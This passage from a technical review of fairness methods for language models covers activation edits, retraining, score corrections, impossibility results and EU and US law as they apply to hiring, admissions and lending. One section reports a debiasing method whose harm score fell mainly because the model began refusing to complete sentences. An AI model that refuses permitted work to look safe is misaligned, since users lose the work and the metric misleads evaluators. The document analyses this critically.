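Nguyen and Tan used a method called distributed alignment search to look for a set of directions, which they call a race subspace, chosen by its effect on decisions. For example, one university applicant is called Scott and another, with different grades, is called Deandre. The researchers first record what the model decides when Scott's file carries Deandre's name. They then copy part of the activations from Deandre's run into Scott's run and check whether the model reaches the recorded decision. Training adjusts which part they copy until the decisions match as closely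 as possible.

The best results came from the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. In Gemma 2B, copying the subspace (500 of 2,048 dimensions) reproduced the effect of changing the name in up to 85% of test cases. Guessing would score about 50%.

One debiasing method replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with an average over applicants of all races, which resembles affine editing. In university admissions, this cut Gemma's BiasScore from 13.54 to 5.75 and raised overall acceptance by 5 points. Projecting the subspace out lowered the score more, to 2.60, and raised acceptance by 7.6 points.

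In the hiring task, averaging lowered the score from 8.55 to 5.31, but projection made Gemma reject everyone. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect in both tasks, so a large edit can cause this failure even when the edit has nothing to do with race.

The averaging edit also overcorrected somewhat, which is visible in the acceptance rates but not in the BiasScore. Before the edit, Gemma admitted 62% of White applicants and 49.75% of Black applicants. Afterward, it admitted 57.5% and 62.75%, so a gap of about 12 points favoring White applicants became a gap of about 5 points favoring Black applicants.

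Llama 3.2 3B did much worse. In admissions, the edit lowered its BiasScore from 14.20 to 9.58, but the model switched from favouring Asian applicants over White ones to the reverse. In hiring, the score rose from 26.79 to 37.84. The share of Asian applicants offered jobs fell from 83% to 19.75%, while the share of White applicants offered jobs rose from 50% to 84.5%. Nguyen and Tan attribute the poor results to a weaker race subspace, which matched the effect of changing the name in at most about 74% of cases.

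Gemma's admissions subspace also worked for hiring, where it reduced the BiasScore from 7.28 to 2.67 and raised acceptance by about 4 points. But when the same admissions information appeared as a bulleted list, acceptance fell from about 41% to 4%. The BiasScore also fell, from 9.50 to 3.11, but the model was then rejecting almost every applicant. The list prompt also said the university accepted 20% of applicants, while the original said 1%, so the layout may not be the only cause.

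Transfer in the opposite direction worked better. A subspace from the list format reduced the BiasScore on the original prompt from 10.94 to 6.44 and raised acceptance by only 2 points. When the profile stated race explicitly, the admissions subspace reduced the score from 22.32 to 4.83, but averaging all the activations at that layer did almost as well. In Llama, no subspace transferred usefully to another setting.

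### Why one edit transferred better

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether an edit works outside the setting that produced it. They also differed in nearly every design choice.

| | Karvonen and Marks | Nguyen and Tan |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 12 to 27 billion parameters | 2 to 3 billion parameters |
| What the edit changes | One direction each for race and gender | A race subspace of 500 or 1,000 dimensions |
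| How they found it | Difference between average activations | Training to reproduce changes in decisions |
| Where they applied it | Every token at every layer | The last token at one layer |

The size of the subspace is probably important. It takes up about a quarter of the dimensions in Gemma 2B, so it can easily contain other information, such as how the prompt presents the applicant or how selective the university is. Training keeps whatever helps reproduce decisions in one format, and some of that may not apply to other formats. A single average difference has much less room for unrelated information.

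It may also matter which tokens are edited. By the last token, the model has combined the name with the grades and the instructions. Editing all tokens can reduce the group signal near the name, before the model combines it with the rest of the prompt. The edit also repeats at each later layer, so it can remove the signal if it reappears.

Model size is another possible explanation. Larger models may represent race more consistently across prompts, and Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 3B also collapsed when the prompt merely asked them to be fair. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Applying the difference of averages to Gemma 2B, or a race subspace to Gemma-2 27B, would help separate their effects. Until then, the better evidence favours a small edit at all layers. That edit transferred well in four models from two families, but it may not do so in others. The engineer should repeat the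 audit whenever the prompt format changes.

### Erasure without group labels

In both studies, the researchers assigned the names in the texts. An employer who wants to calculate a direction from real files may have no record of applicants' race or gender.

In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced group labels with people's descriptions of themselves. The task was to predict whether readers had rated an answer on the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange as helpful. They processed each author's answer and profile text separately, then calculated which directions in the two sets of activations varied together. They removed the 50 strongest of these directions from the answers' activations and trained a classifier on what remained.

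Their gap measures how much the classifier's rate of correct predictions varies between groups, among both helpful and unhelpful answers. It therefore relates to the equal-error target. On the programming site Stack Overflow, the gap between authors' countries fell from 11.5 to 2.0 points, averaged over three models. Erasure with actual country labels left a gap of 3.4 points, and removing 50 random directions left 10.8. Prediction accuracy fell from 67.4% to 65.1%.

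Results elsewhere were mixed. On the English language site, the gap between countries fell only from 10.1 to 9.4 points. The gender gap fell from 11.6 to 10.4 on Super User, a site about computers, but rose from 0.3 to 1.5 on Stack Overflow. The method also removed far more directions than erasure with labels did, which may explain some of its advantage.

An applicant's personal statement could serve the same purpose as a profile text, but it describes qualifications as well as background, so removing everything that varies with it could delete information the employer needs. Checking the result still requires group labels for at least a test sample, as it did for Shao and colleagues.

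### Equal approvals with a race signal inside

A model can also show no gap in its decisions while its activations differ by group. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) examined such a case in a preliminary draft, *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for a White or Black name. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names.

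The decision changed with the name in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black one. The 95% interval extends about 0.6 points on each side of the gap, which is strong evidence that approval rates are nearly equal for this prompt. This result doesn't generalise to other uses, since the same model clearly favoured Black candidates in the Meta hiring test.

The activations still differed between the Black and White versions. Tripathy and Buckmann calculated the average difference at each layer and found that it grew steadily until just before the last layer. They interpret this as the model amplifying a signal about race. But the difference was about 1% of the size of the activations both in the middle of the model and near the end, so much of the growth seems to reflect larger activations in general.

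They then used steering to test whether the signal could affect decisions. From 100 pairs, they took the 32 applications with White names that the model had approved, and shifted the model's internal representations toward those for Black names by up to 40 times the average difference. At several middle layers, the largest shift turned nearly all 32 approvals into denials.

This shows that moving the activations far enough along that direction can affect the decision. Actually changing the name moved the activations by about one average difference and hardly changed the model's decisions. Forty times that difference is roughly 40% of the size of the activations, far more than a name would normally cause.

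Tripathy and Buckmann also conclude that the hidden bias is asymmetric, because pushing denied applications with Black names towards the White average produced few approvals. But this comparison changes the starting decision as well as the direction of the push, so the same result would appear if any strong disturbance made the model more likely to deny a loan. A fairer comparison would push approved applications with Black names towards the White average. The appendix appears to include this test, but its text describes the applications as denied, so the result is unclear. The appendix also reports no substantial shift from denial to approval in either direction, which fits the simpler explanation that denials are easier to induce than approvals.

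Some evidence suggests that the direction matters. In Qwen2.5 14B, steering had the strongest effect on applications with Black names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. A general tendency to deny loans therefore explains the results less completely, but the reversal is also evidence against a shared hidden bias against Black applicants. In Llama 3.1 8B, strong steering mostly made the answers incoherent.

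As a placebo, they calculated vectors from pairs in which both names belonged to the same racial group. These flipped far fewer approvals, but they were also much shorter, and the draft reports no adjustment for length. Multiplying both kinds of vector by the same number therefore meant that the placebo changed the model's representations less, so the comparison can't separate the effect of race from the effect of vector length. Placebo and random vectors of equal length would be a better test, especially since removing random dimensions was enough to make Gemma 2B reject everyone.

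*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) used vectors for expertise and found that some models' internal estimates of a person's expertise differed between demographic groups, even when tests of the models' answers showed no difference. Steering along these vectors changed hiring rates in the task from Karvonen and Marks. Estimated expertise is a more plausible influence on a hiring decision than race alone, and an edit that removes only a race direction might leave the group difference in estimated expertise.

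A group difference in a model's activations is a reason to test more prompts and more kinds of decision, but it is not enough reason to edit the model. If the model's decisions show no gap, an edit has no gap to remove and could create one, including on an attribute it did not target. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that people can deliberately undo the model's equal treatment, so an audit supports conclusions only about the system as tested.

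## Retraining or editing the model's weights

Changing the weights alters the model itself, so the corrected version needs no extra software, whereas activation edits have to be applied every time the model runs. The computing power and data required vary widely. *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that training a 7-billion-parameter model on human feedback typically takes several GPUs for days. Light retraining, which trains a small add-on called an adapter and leaves the original weights alone, may need only a few hundred examples.

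### Training on swapped cases

Counterfactual data augmentation copies each training example with the group terms swapped. For example, a loan file for Mr Baker is copied with the name changed to Ms Baker, and the correct answer stays the same. Training then minimises the sum of −log p(correct answer) over both versions. If the correct answer is yes and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 in one version and 0.4 in the other, the two terms are 0.51 and 0.92. Training adjusts the model more strongly for the version with the larger term, which narrows the difference between the two probabilities.

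The result depends on the answers in the training data. If an employer uses its own past decisions as the answers, the model learns from the swapped copies to ignore the name, but it also learns to repeat any unfair treatment of proxies such as career breaks.

Swapping can also reduce bias on one attribute while increasing it on another. *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama-2 on StereoSet and on CrowS-Pairs, a similar benchmark of stereotyped sentences. The ideal score on both is 50. On StereoSet, swapping lowered the gender score from 70.6 to 64.0 but raised the race score from 63.0 to 67.2. On CrowS-Pairs, the gender score fell from 60.3 to 58.3, while the race score rose from 67.6 to 71.4.

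### Penalising differences within a pair

Lan and colleagues' own method needs no correct answers. It penalises the model for giving different predictions when only the group term differs. For two versions with predictions p_A and p_B, and m as the average of the two, the loss is

L = ½ KL(p_A ‖ m) + ½ KL(p_B ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log(p/m) over the possible answers. If the chance of a yes is 0.6 under name A and 0.4 under name B, m is 0.5 for each answer. Both KL terms are then 0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5), or about 0.020, so the loss is also 0.020. The loss is zero when the two predictions are identical.

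The loss is also zero if every applicant has a 1% chance under both names. An owner who applies this loss to decisions should therefore add a second term that penalises wrong answers or large departures from the original model.

The penalty also compares probabilities, whereas an audit counts decisions. A pair with 90% and 70% chances of a yes has a loss of 0.032, even though yes is the likelier answer both times. A pair with 51% and 49% chances has a loss of only 0.0002, even though the decision changes. Training may therefore concentrate on pairs that already get the same decision.

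On Llama-2, the penalty lowered the CrowS-Pairs scores to 54.1 for gender and 55.6 for race. On TinyBERT, a much smaller model, the overall score fell from 58.2 to 46.2, below the ideal of 50. Lan and colleagues regard this as an improvement because 46.2 is closer to 50 than 58.2 is. In a model that makes decisions, the same change would be an overcorrection.

### Preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. For each response, r is the log of its probability under the model in training minus the log of its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The loss is −log σ(β(r_preferred − r_rejected)), where σ turns log-odds into a probability and β is a chosen setting. Minimising this loss makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one.

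*Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) used DPO to train three models on 8,000 dialogues in which the preferred reply was the less gender-biased one. Bias scores fell more on questions whose text didn't contain the answer than on questions whose text did.

Training on preference data suits text better than decisions. An annotator can see that one reply is more sexist than another, but a yes or no on one résumé doesn't reveal bias. Preference data for screening would have to specify the right decision for each résumé and keep that decision the same when only the applicant's name changes.

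### Editing or removing selected weights

Targeted editing changes only a small part of the model. BiasEdit (Xu et al., 2025) trains small auxiliary networks to compute changes to selected weights. One term in the training objective brings the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite closer together, and a second limits damage to the model's general language ability.

Pruning removes individual neurons, the units inside a layer that each output one number. Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, ran small models on 70 pairs of English prompts. In one pair, for example, one prompt was about a Christian job applicant and the other about a Muslim applicant. They scored each neuron by the average absolute difference in its output between the two prompts in a pair, then set the weights of the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

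An absolute difference shows that a neuron responds to the group but not which group it helps. Suppose one neuron adds 0.3 to men's margins and another subtracts 0.2, giving them a net advantage of 0.1. Removing the first neuron leaves men with a disadvantage of 0.2.

Removing neurons had erratic effects on bias. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing five neurons chosen for religion lowered the religious bias score on BBQ questions without an answer from 5.3% to 3.7%, but raised it on questions with an answer from 3.7% to 4.6%. Removing 40 raised both scores to over 6.6%. In the 3B version, removing 20 lowered the score on questions without an answer from 6.0% to 1.5%, but moved the score on questions with an answer from 3.8% to −1.7%, a bias against the stereotype.

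The effects on generated text were no more predictable. Removing five neurons chosen for race changed one continuation so that a police officer searched a Black man instead of threatening to shoot him. In another continuation, the same edit added neighbours who hated a Latino family.

The 1B model kept an average of 99.5% of its scores on general tests after losing 40 neurons, or 0.03% of its total. Martra and colleagues conclude that bias and general ability depend on separable circuits, but removing 40 random neurons might have done equally little damage.

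*Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective score. One version ranks neurons by how much they contribute to a lopsided guess about a person's group, so neurons that counteract the imbalance rank low. The method then holds the chosen neurons' outputs at a fixed value without changing any weights. The paper's tests also used stereotype scores.

### Benchmark scores and actual decisions

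Few studies from 2025 and 2026 retrain a model and then measure decisions about people. Korkmaz, Nair and colleagues (2025) come close in *Foundation Models at Work*. They trained a model to rewrite job advertisements and rewarded it when a recommendation engine matched the new text to a more diverse set of candidates. They tested it on a public hiring dataset and a real hiring platform. They measured an outcome that matters to applicants, but not whether a screening model treats identical applicants alike.

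For most weight-based methods, the best available comparison uses benchmark scores. *Debias It Yourself* (Raj, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) re-tested several earlier methods on the same models. The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with the ideal score in each heading. Bias-aware fine-tuning is a form of light retraining.

| Method | CrowS-Pairs (50) | StereoSet (50) | BBQ, no answer in text (0) | BBQ, answer in text (0) | WinoBias (0) |
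|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.2 | 58.3 | 7.4 | 3.0 | 0.28 |
| Bias-aware fine-tuning | 63.0 | 57.0 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 0.28 |
| DPO | 63.2 | 15.5 | 0.6 | 35.5 | 0.28 |
| BiasEdit | 52.1 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 5.9 | 0.28 |

No method improved every score. DPO almost eliminated the bias on questions without an answer but made it far worse on questions with one. The DPO recipe came from a study of information retrieval, so its failure is weak evidence against DPO designed for social bias. BiasEdit brought the CrowS-Pairs score close to the ideal but hardly changed the StereoSet score and did not change the WinoBias score. When BiasEdit was applied to Llama 3.3 70B, the StereoSet score was 0, as far below the ideal as possible, and the model's reasoning accuracy dropped sharply.

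Raj and colleagues' own training method uses synthetic examples based on psychological techniques for reducing prejudice. In one technique, the response identifies a stereotype, explains why it is unfair and replaces it. Each run used 480 training examples, about a sixth of them general instructions unrelated to bias. The researchers built the examples without benchmark questions, so the benchmarks were a held-out test.

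Training alone did little to reduce bias. Across three models and six bias measures, two of the 18 changes were improvements whose 95% interval excluded zero, and one was a deterioration. The models kept their reasoning accuracy. The largest improvements came from having the models revise their answers in a second pass, with or without the training.

An owner who trains on paired applications should similarly reserve some names, jobs and résumés for testing, because testing on the training pairs would show only that the model had learned those pairs.

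### Harm scores that fall because the model refuses

Raj and colleagues also had Llama 3.1 8B complete sentences from HONEST, a test of hurtful completions about people. GPT-5.5 scored 50 completions per method. The harm score runs from 0 to 6, and the other two from 0 to 2.

| Version | Harm | Refusal or deflection | Respectful, specific content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.96 | 0.10 | 1.66 |
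| Training only | 0.76 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| Training and revision | 0.10 | 1.94 | 0.14 |

Training and revision together cut harm by about 90%, but mostly because the model began refusing to complete the sentences. If screening software treated a missing answer as a no, each refusal would become a rejection. Training alone cut harm by about 20% without increasing refusals, so that improvement is more credible.

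Retraining can also make a model answer more questions. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), Mistral 7B answered 3,441 of 3,847 questions before training aimed at gender bias and 3,822 after it. A bias score based only on answered questions would then cover different questions before and after training, so an auditor should compare scores on the questions the model answered both times.

A second open-ended test shows that a harm score can also fall without the average gap between groups shrinking. Raj and colleagues put the debiasing steps in the model's prompt, with no retraining, and used a classifier to rate how it described people from different groups. In sentences about how others regarded a person, negative descriptions fell from 20.9% to 6.6%, with no refusals, but the average difference between paired groups stayed at about 9 points. The racial difference reversed, as negative descriptions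 fell from 34.2% to 1.0% for Black people and from 11.8% to 9.0% for White people.

### Whether safety training caused the lean toward women and minorities

Many recent models favor women and Black applicants. Arcuschin and colleagues conjecture that this is because safety training overcorrected, and Gao and colleagues call their results consistent with changes in training after 2023. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) makes a similar suggestion because GPT-4o invents far more female characters than GPT-2 XL. But those two models also differ in size, data and age, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

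A cleaner test compares a base model, trained only to predict text, with its post-trained version, which the developer has taught to follow instructions and avoid harm. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten such pairs. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates across 177 occupations. The résumés explicitly stated gender, race and disability status.

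Post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large because the starting values were tiny. The table converts the published coefficients into the chance of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate and the amount of work experience that would have the same effect.

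| Candidate | Chance, base → post-trained | Equivalent experience in months, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, against a man | 50.6% → 53.2% | +3.3 → +3.8 |
| Black, against White | 50.5% → 52.4% | +2.4 → +2.9 |
| Disabled, against non-disabled | 49.1% → 47.8% | −4.4 → −2.6 |

Post-training clearly increased how often the models favored women and Black candidates, but only slightly increased the amount of experience equivalent to that advantage. The base models chose almost at random, and post-training made them respond more strongly to qualifications as well as demographics. It multiplied the weights on gender and race by about five and those on qualifications by 3.4 to 4.5. The disability penalty shrank relative to the weight on experience.

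The experiment supports part of the hypothesis. Post-training increased the lean, and the matched design makes that a causal result. But the base models already leaned the same way, and most of the increase came with a general increase in decisiveness. Using a base model wouldn't solve the problem for an employer, because it would also lean and would barely respond to qualifications.

The comparison also covers all of post-training, not just safety training. Wang and colleagues looked for a more specific cause in the safety data for Olmo 3, a model with public training data. Examples that advocated equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender, and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the different treatment of disabled candidates, but it is only a correlation. Training the same base model with and without the safety examples would test the link directly.

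Other evidence makes a single general push toward disadvantaged groups less likely. GPT-3.5-turbo also had post-training with human feedback, yet it favoured White and male names. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained base models on human preferences and found little change in their covert biases, which don't depend on an explicit group label. Those smaller training runs may not resemble a commercial developer's, and covert associations are not hiring decisions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were up to three times more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases about 89 cents for every dollar offered to an otherwise identical man. A general preference for women should have raised their pay too.

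### Whether the correction lasts

Later training can undo debiasing, even when that training has nothing to do with fairness. For example, a lender might debias a model and then train it on old loan files to teach it the bank's procedures. If loan officers approved one group more readily in those files, the model can relearn that preference. Light debiasing may be especially easy to reverse if the model still represents group membership and has only learned to use it less.

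There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest experiment shows that preference training can introduce a bias into a balanced model. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) added signatures with gendered and racially distinctive names to pairs of responses, then simulated 60 annotators who preferred certain signatures. An annotator with the average preference would choose the favoured signature about 73% of the time between equally good responses. After ordinary DPO, a model that had used the signatures equally often gave the favoured one a probability of 96%.

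The loss explains why the model ended up more biased than its annotators. If annotators' shared preference adds c to the log-odds of their votes, fitting those votes perfectly multiplies the model's odds by e^(c/β). With c = 1 and an illustrative β of 0.3, the odds rise 28-fold, which raises a 50% probability to 97%.

Ferrara and colleagues' correction adds a term to the loss that represents the annotators' bias. When only one of the two responses has the favoured attribute, this term can account for part of the vote, so the model doesn't have to learn the preference. The correction removed 81% to 95% of the shift. The owner has to name the attribute in advance. The owner must also choose how often the model should produce it, because votes alone can't show whether annotators are biased or the attribute deserves its advantage. The default is the model's original rate. The experiment measured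 signatures in generated text, so the correction's effect on decisions about applicants is untested.

The owner should repeat the paired audit after a vendor update, a change in the weights' numerical precision, or any further training, even if the new data never mention race or gender. An adapter trained for one version of a model needs retesting before use with another. Each audit should use the same held-out pairs and record acceptance rates, refusals and accuracy as well as the gap. Keeping the previous weights lets the owner revert to them if the gap returns.

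## Correcting scores and decisions after the model has answered

An operator who rents a closed model can't edit its weights or activations but can adjust its scores, move the cut-off for a yes, or have someone check its decisions. Some of these corrections require knowing each new applicant's group. Employers and lenders often lack that information, and the law may limit how they use it.

| Correction | What the operator does | Must the operator know the applicant's group? |
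|---|---|---|
| Group offset | Subtracts an estimated bias from one group's scores | Yes |
| Group thresholds | Sets a separate cut-off for each group | Yes, or a good estimate |
| Averaging over swaps | Runs each case under several names or orders and averages the answers | No |
| Second model | Has another model check the decision | No |
| Human review | Has a person check the decision | No |

Rewriting the model's finished text also counts as an output method, but a more politely worded rejection is still a rejection.

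### Subtracting an offset

A paired audit can measure how much a group signal shifts the model's log-odds of a yes. The operator can then subtract this offset from the score of every applicant in the favoured group. This requires token probabilities. If the provider hides them, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025), in *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, suggest sampling several answers or asking the model to state its confidence.

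A single offset works only if the bias is the same everywhere. Suppose an employer uses one model to fill an engineering job and an accounting job, with equal numbers of applicants. The model favours group A by 0.8 in engineering and not at all in accounting. Every applicant from group B has a 50% chance of a yes. The average bias is 0.4, so the employer subtracts 0.4 from every group A applicant's score.

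| Job | Group B | Group A before | Gap before | Group A after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50% | 69% | +19 points | 60% | +10 points |
| Accounting | 50% | 50% | 0 | 40% | −10 points |

The average gap, which was between 9 and 10 points, falls to zero. But accounting, where the model had treated the groups equally, now has a 10-point gap against group A, and engineering still has one in group A's favour.

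Estimating a separate offset for each job would solve this, but each job would need enough pairs for its own audit. The bias may also vary within a job, for instance between applicants with and without a career break.

### Averaging over swapped names and orders

*CAFP* (2026) proposes a correction that doesn't need an estimate of the bias. The operator queries the model once with each value of the protected attribute and averages the predictions. In the engineering job, every applicant would get the average of 69% and 50%, or about 60%. In accounting, every applicant would get 50%. The gap is zero in both jobs, and the operator doesn't need to know each applicant's group.

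To average out the effect of names, the operator has to run every file under the same fixed list of names. Two files that differ only in the name then produce the same versions and so the same average. If the software instead kept each applicant's own name and added one from the other group, otherwise identical applicants named Todd and Brad could still get different averages, because the model might react differently to their names.

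If the model returns only yes or no, the operator also needs a rule for cases where the answer changes with the name. In the earlier example of a lender with 1,000 applications, the model accepted 340 under both names and 60 under only one. The lender would approve 400 applications if it required a yes under either name, and 340 if it required a yes under both. Both rules treat the names equally, so the choice depends on how many loans the lender wants to make.

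Deleting the name gives the same guarantee with a single query, so averaging is mainly useful when deletion causes problems. For example, a redaction placeholder led GPT-4o to refuse many résumés. Neither method removes the effect of proxies, and averaging is wrong when the attribute is relevant to the decision, as a patient's sex can be.

Side-by-side comparisons need a second kind of swap because models favour the candidate listed first as well as the woman. In Rozado's experiment, they chose the first candidate 63.5% of the time and the woman 56.9% of the time. If these two effects add up in log-odds, a model choosing between equally good candidates would pick the woman about 70% of the time when she is listed first and 43% when she is listed second. Averaging over the two orders removes the advantage of position but not of gender, because the model would still pick the woman about 56%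 of the time. Removing both requires four queries, one for each combination of candidate order and name assignment.

### Different cut-offs for different groups

Subtracting 0.4 from group A's scores and accepting everyone above zero gives the same decisions as leaving the scores alone and accepting group A only above 0.4. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out this equivalence in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They use past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that people did or didn't repay, to choose cut-offs that aim at equal errors, whereas the offset from a paired audit is chosen to meet the same-decision target.

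Equalised odds requires both false-positive and false-negative rates to be equal across groups. Equal opportunity, a weaker version, requires equal error rates only among the qualified people in each group. One fixed cut-off per group is enough for equal opportunity when the scores vary continuously, but equalised odds may require making some decisions at random.

For example, suppose a model accepts 80% of qualified and 20% of unqualified applicants in group A, but 60% and 20% in group B. With only these yes-or-no answers, the operator can't raise the 60% without also accepting more unqualified people from B. The operator can, however, equalize the error rates by making the decisions about group A worse. If the operator ignores the model for a random third of A's applicants and accepts one in five of them at random, qualified applicants from A also have a 60% chance of acceptance and unqualified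 ones still have a 20% chance, but nobody in group B is better off.

Hardt and colleagues argue that this gives the decision maker an incentive to collect better information about the group the model predicts worst, because that group limits the model's performance for everyone. The argument is fair for a lender that can improve its data, but it doesn't help the qualified applicants whom the lender rejects at random in the meantime.

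Their method also can't determine why a gap exists. They construct two cases in which scores, groups and outcomes follow the same statistical pattern. In one, the score uses group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the languages spoken at home. In the other, it uses only wealth, which directly predicts repayment and differs between the groups. Any method that uses only scores, groups and outcomes has to treat the two cases alike. A paired audit can provide some of the missing evidence, because swapping the name would change the score if the model used the name directly.

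*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a narrower correction, the reject-option method, which changes decisions only when the score falls within a chosen band around the cut-off. Within that band, two applicants with the same score can get different decisions because of their groups.

### Why calibration and equal errors conflict

Many operators also want a score to mean the same thing for everyone. A score is calibrated within each group if, for example, three quarters of the people in each group who score 75% turn out to be qualified. When the groups have different shares of qualified people, this kind of calibration generally conflicts with equal error rates.

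Suppose 200 people apply from each group, and 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified. The model scores everyone either 75% or 25%, both perfectly calibrated, and the operator accepts everyone who scores 75%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 75% | 140 people, 105 qualified | 60 people, 45 qualified |
| Score 25% | 60 people, 15 qualified | 140 people, 35 qualified |
| Qualified people accepted | 105 of 120 (88%) | 45 of 80 (56%) |
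| Unqualified people accepted | 35 of 80 (44%) | 15 of 120 (13%) |

To give qualified applicants from group B the same 88% chance, the operator would have to accept 100 of the group's 140 low scorers. Only 25 of those 100 would be qualified. The share of unqualified applicants accepted from group B would rise to 75%, far above the 44% in group A.

Different scores wouldn't avoid the problem, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Let y be the average score of qualified people and x the average score of unqualified people, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in each group equals the share of people in it who are qualified. That share is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6 and 0.4y + 0.6x = 0.4. The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so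 the model must predict perfectly. If both groups had the same share of qualified people, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

Alexandra Chouldechova proved a closely related result for yes-or-no decisions. An imperfect model can't have equal error rates across groups if the groups have different shares of qualified people and the accepted people in each group are equally likely to be qualified, as they are in the table.

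Even with calibrated scores, a single cut-off can't in general ensure that accepted people from each group are equally likely to be qualified, as *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) shows. If most of the people accepted from group A score 95% and most of those from group B score 76%, a larger share of the accepted people from A will be qualified. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which tested six post-hoc corrections on a system that warns universities about struggling students, also cautions that calibration alone can't eliminate gaps between groups.

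The operator therefore has to choose between keeping scores calibrated and giving qualified people in each group equal chances. A lender that uses the score to set interest rates has a strong reason to keep it calibrated, because otherwise one group would pay too much for its risk. An employer that makes a single yes-or-no decision may care more about equal chances. This conflict doesn't arise for the same-decision target, because averaging over names gives the same answer to files that differ only in the name, whatever the share of qualified people in each group.

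### When the operator doesn't know the group

Xian and colleagues developed a method for closed models that doesn't require knowing which group a new applicant belongs to. In one test, the language model estimated the probability that a person earned over $50,000 a year. It then estimated the probability of each race for that person, both assuming they earned that much and assuming they didn't. A small separate model turned these probabilities into a decision. The operator still needs past cases with known outcomes and groups to train the small model.

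They tested GPT-4o and three open models on five datasets, including income records, predictions of reoffending and short biographies. The method generally gave better combinations of accuracy and fairness than the uncorrected predictions. On one income dataset, it also did better than training on the open models' activations or on the original data when there were fewer than 1,000 training cases. Leaving out the guesses about people's group usually made the results worse. An exception was the reoffending data, where predictions of race from the model's answers were only about 66% accurate, compared with 50% by chance.

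This is good evidence that the outputs of a closed model can be enough for a group-level correction, but it doesn't show that identical applicants are treated equally. The method aims to equalize acceptance rates or error rates across groups, and the decision can depend on the race the model predicts for the applicant.

Wrong guesses about group membership also weaken any correction that depends on them. Suppose a model favours group A by 0.8 in log-odds, and the operator subtracts 0.8 from everyone who seems to belong to A. If the guess is wrong for 20% of each group, the average bias falls only to 0.32. People in group B who are mistaken for members of A, whom the model never favoured, are also penalised, and a 50% chance of a yes becomes 31%.

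### What the law allows

A US job-referral system once ranked applicants by their percentile within their own racial group. According to the National Academies, a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a White applicant with 327 could both reach the 70th percentile for one family of jobs, which gave them the same referral status. Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

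The provision, as printed in the U.S. Code (2011), applies to selection for jobs and promotions. It prohibits adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Group offsets and group thresholds do this if a language model's score counts as the result of an employment-related test, which the provision doesn't settle. It contains no exception for correcting a measured bias.

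Leaving a known bias in place is risky too, because the next provision generally prohibits employment practices in which race or sex is a motivating factor. Averaging over names looks easier to defend than an offset because every applicant goes through the same procedure, but the text doesn't address averaging. The ban on score adjustment covers employment, so a lender has to check other laws.

The main recent change in the European Union concerns the data needed to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and added Article 4a to the EU's AI Act. The article lets organisations process specially protected personal data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Previously, the AI Act gave this permission only to providers of high-risk systems.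 Article 4a extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. It does not require these newly included organisations to look for bias.

Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with measures such as pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
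- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

Under the condition on other data, the employer has no strict need for applicants' real ethnicity if a paired audit, which swaps invented names, is enough to measure the bias. But a paired audit can't show whether real applicants from each group face equal error rates, so checking those rates may justify using ethnicity data. The deletion rule fits a one-off correction better than a threshold that uses the ethnicity of every new applicant. Permission to process ethnicity data doesn't by itself make it lawful to treat applicants differently.

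The regulation also delayed the AI Act's main obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit assessment. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), these obligations now take effect on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.

### Review by a second model

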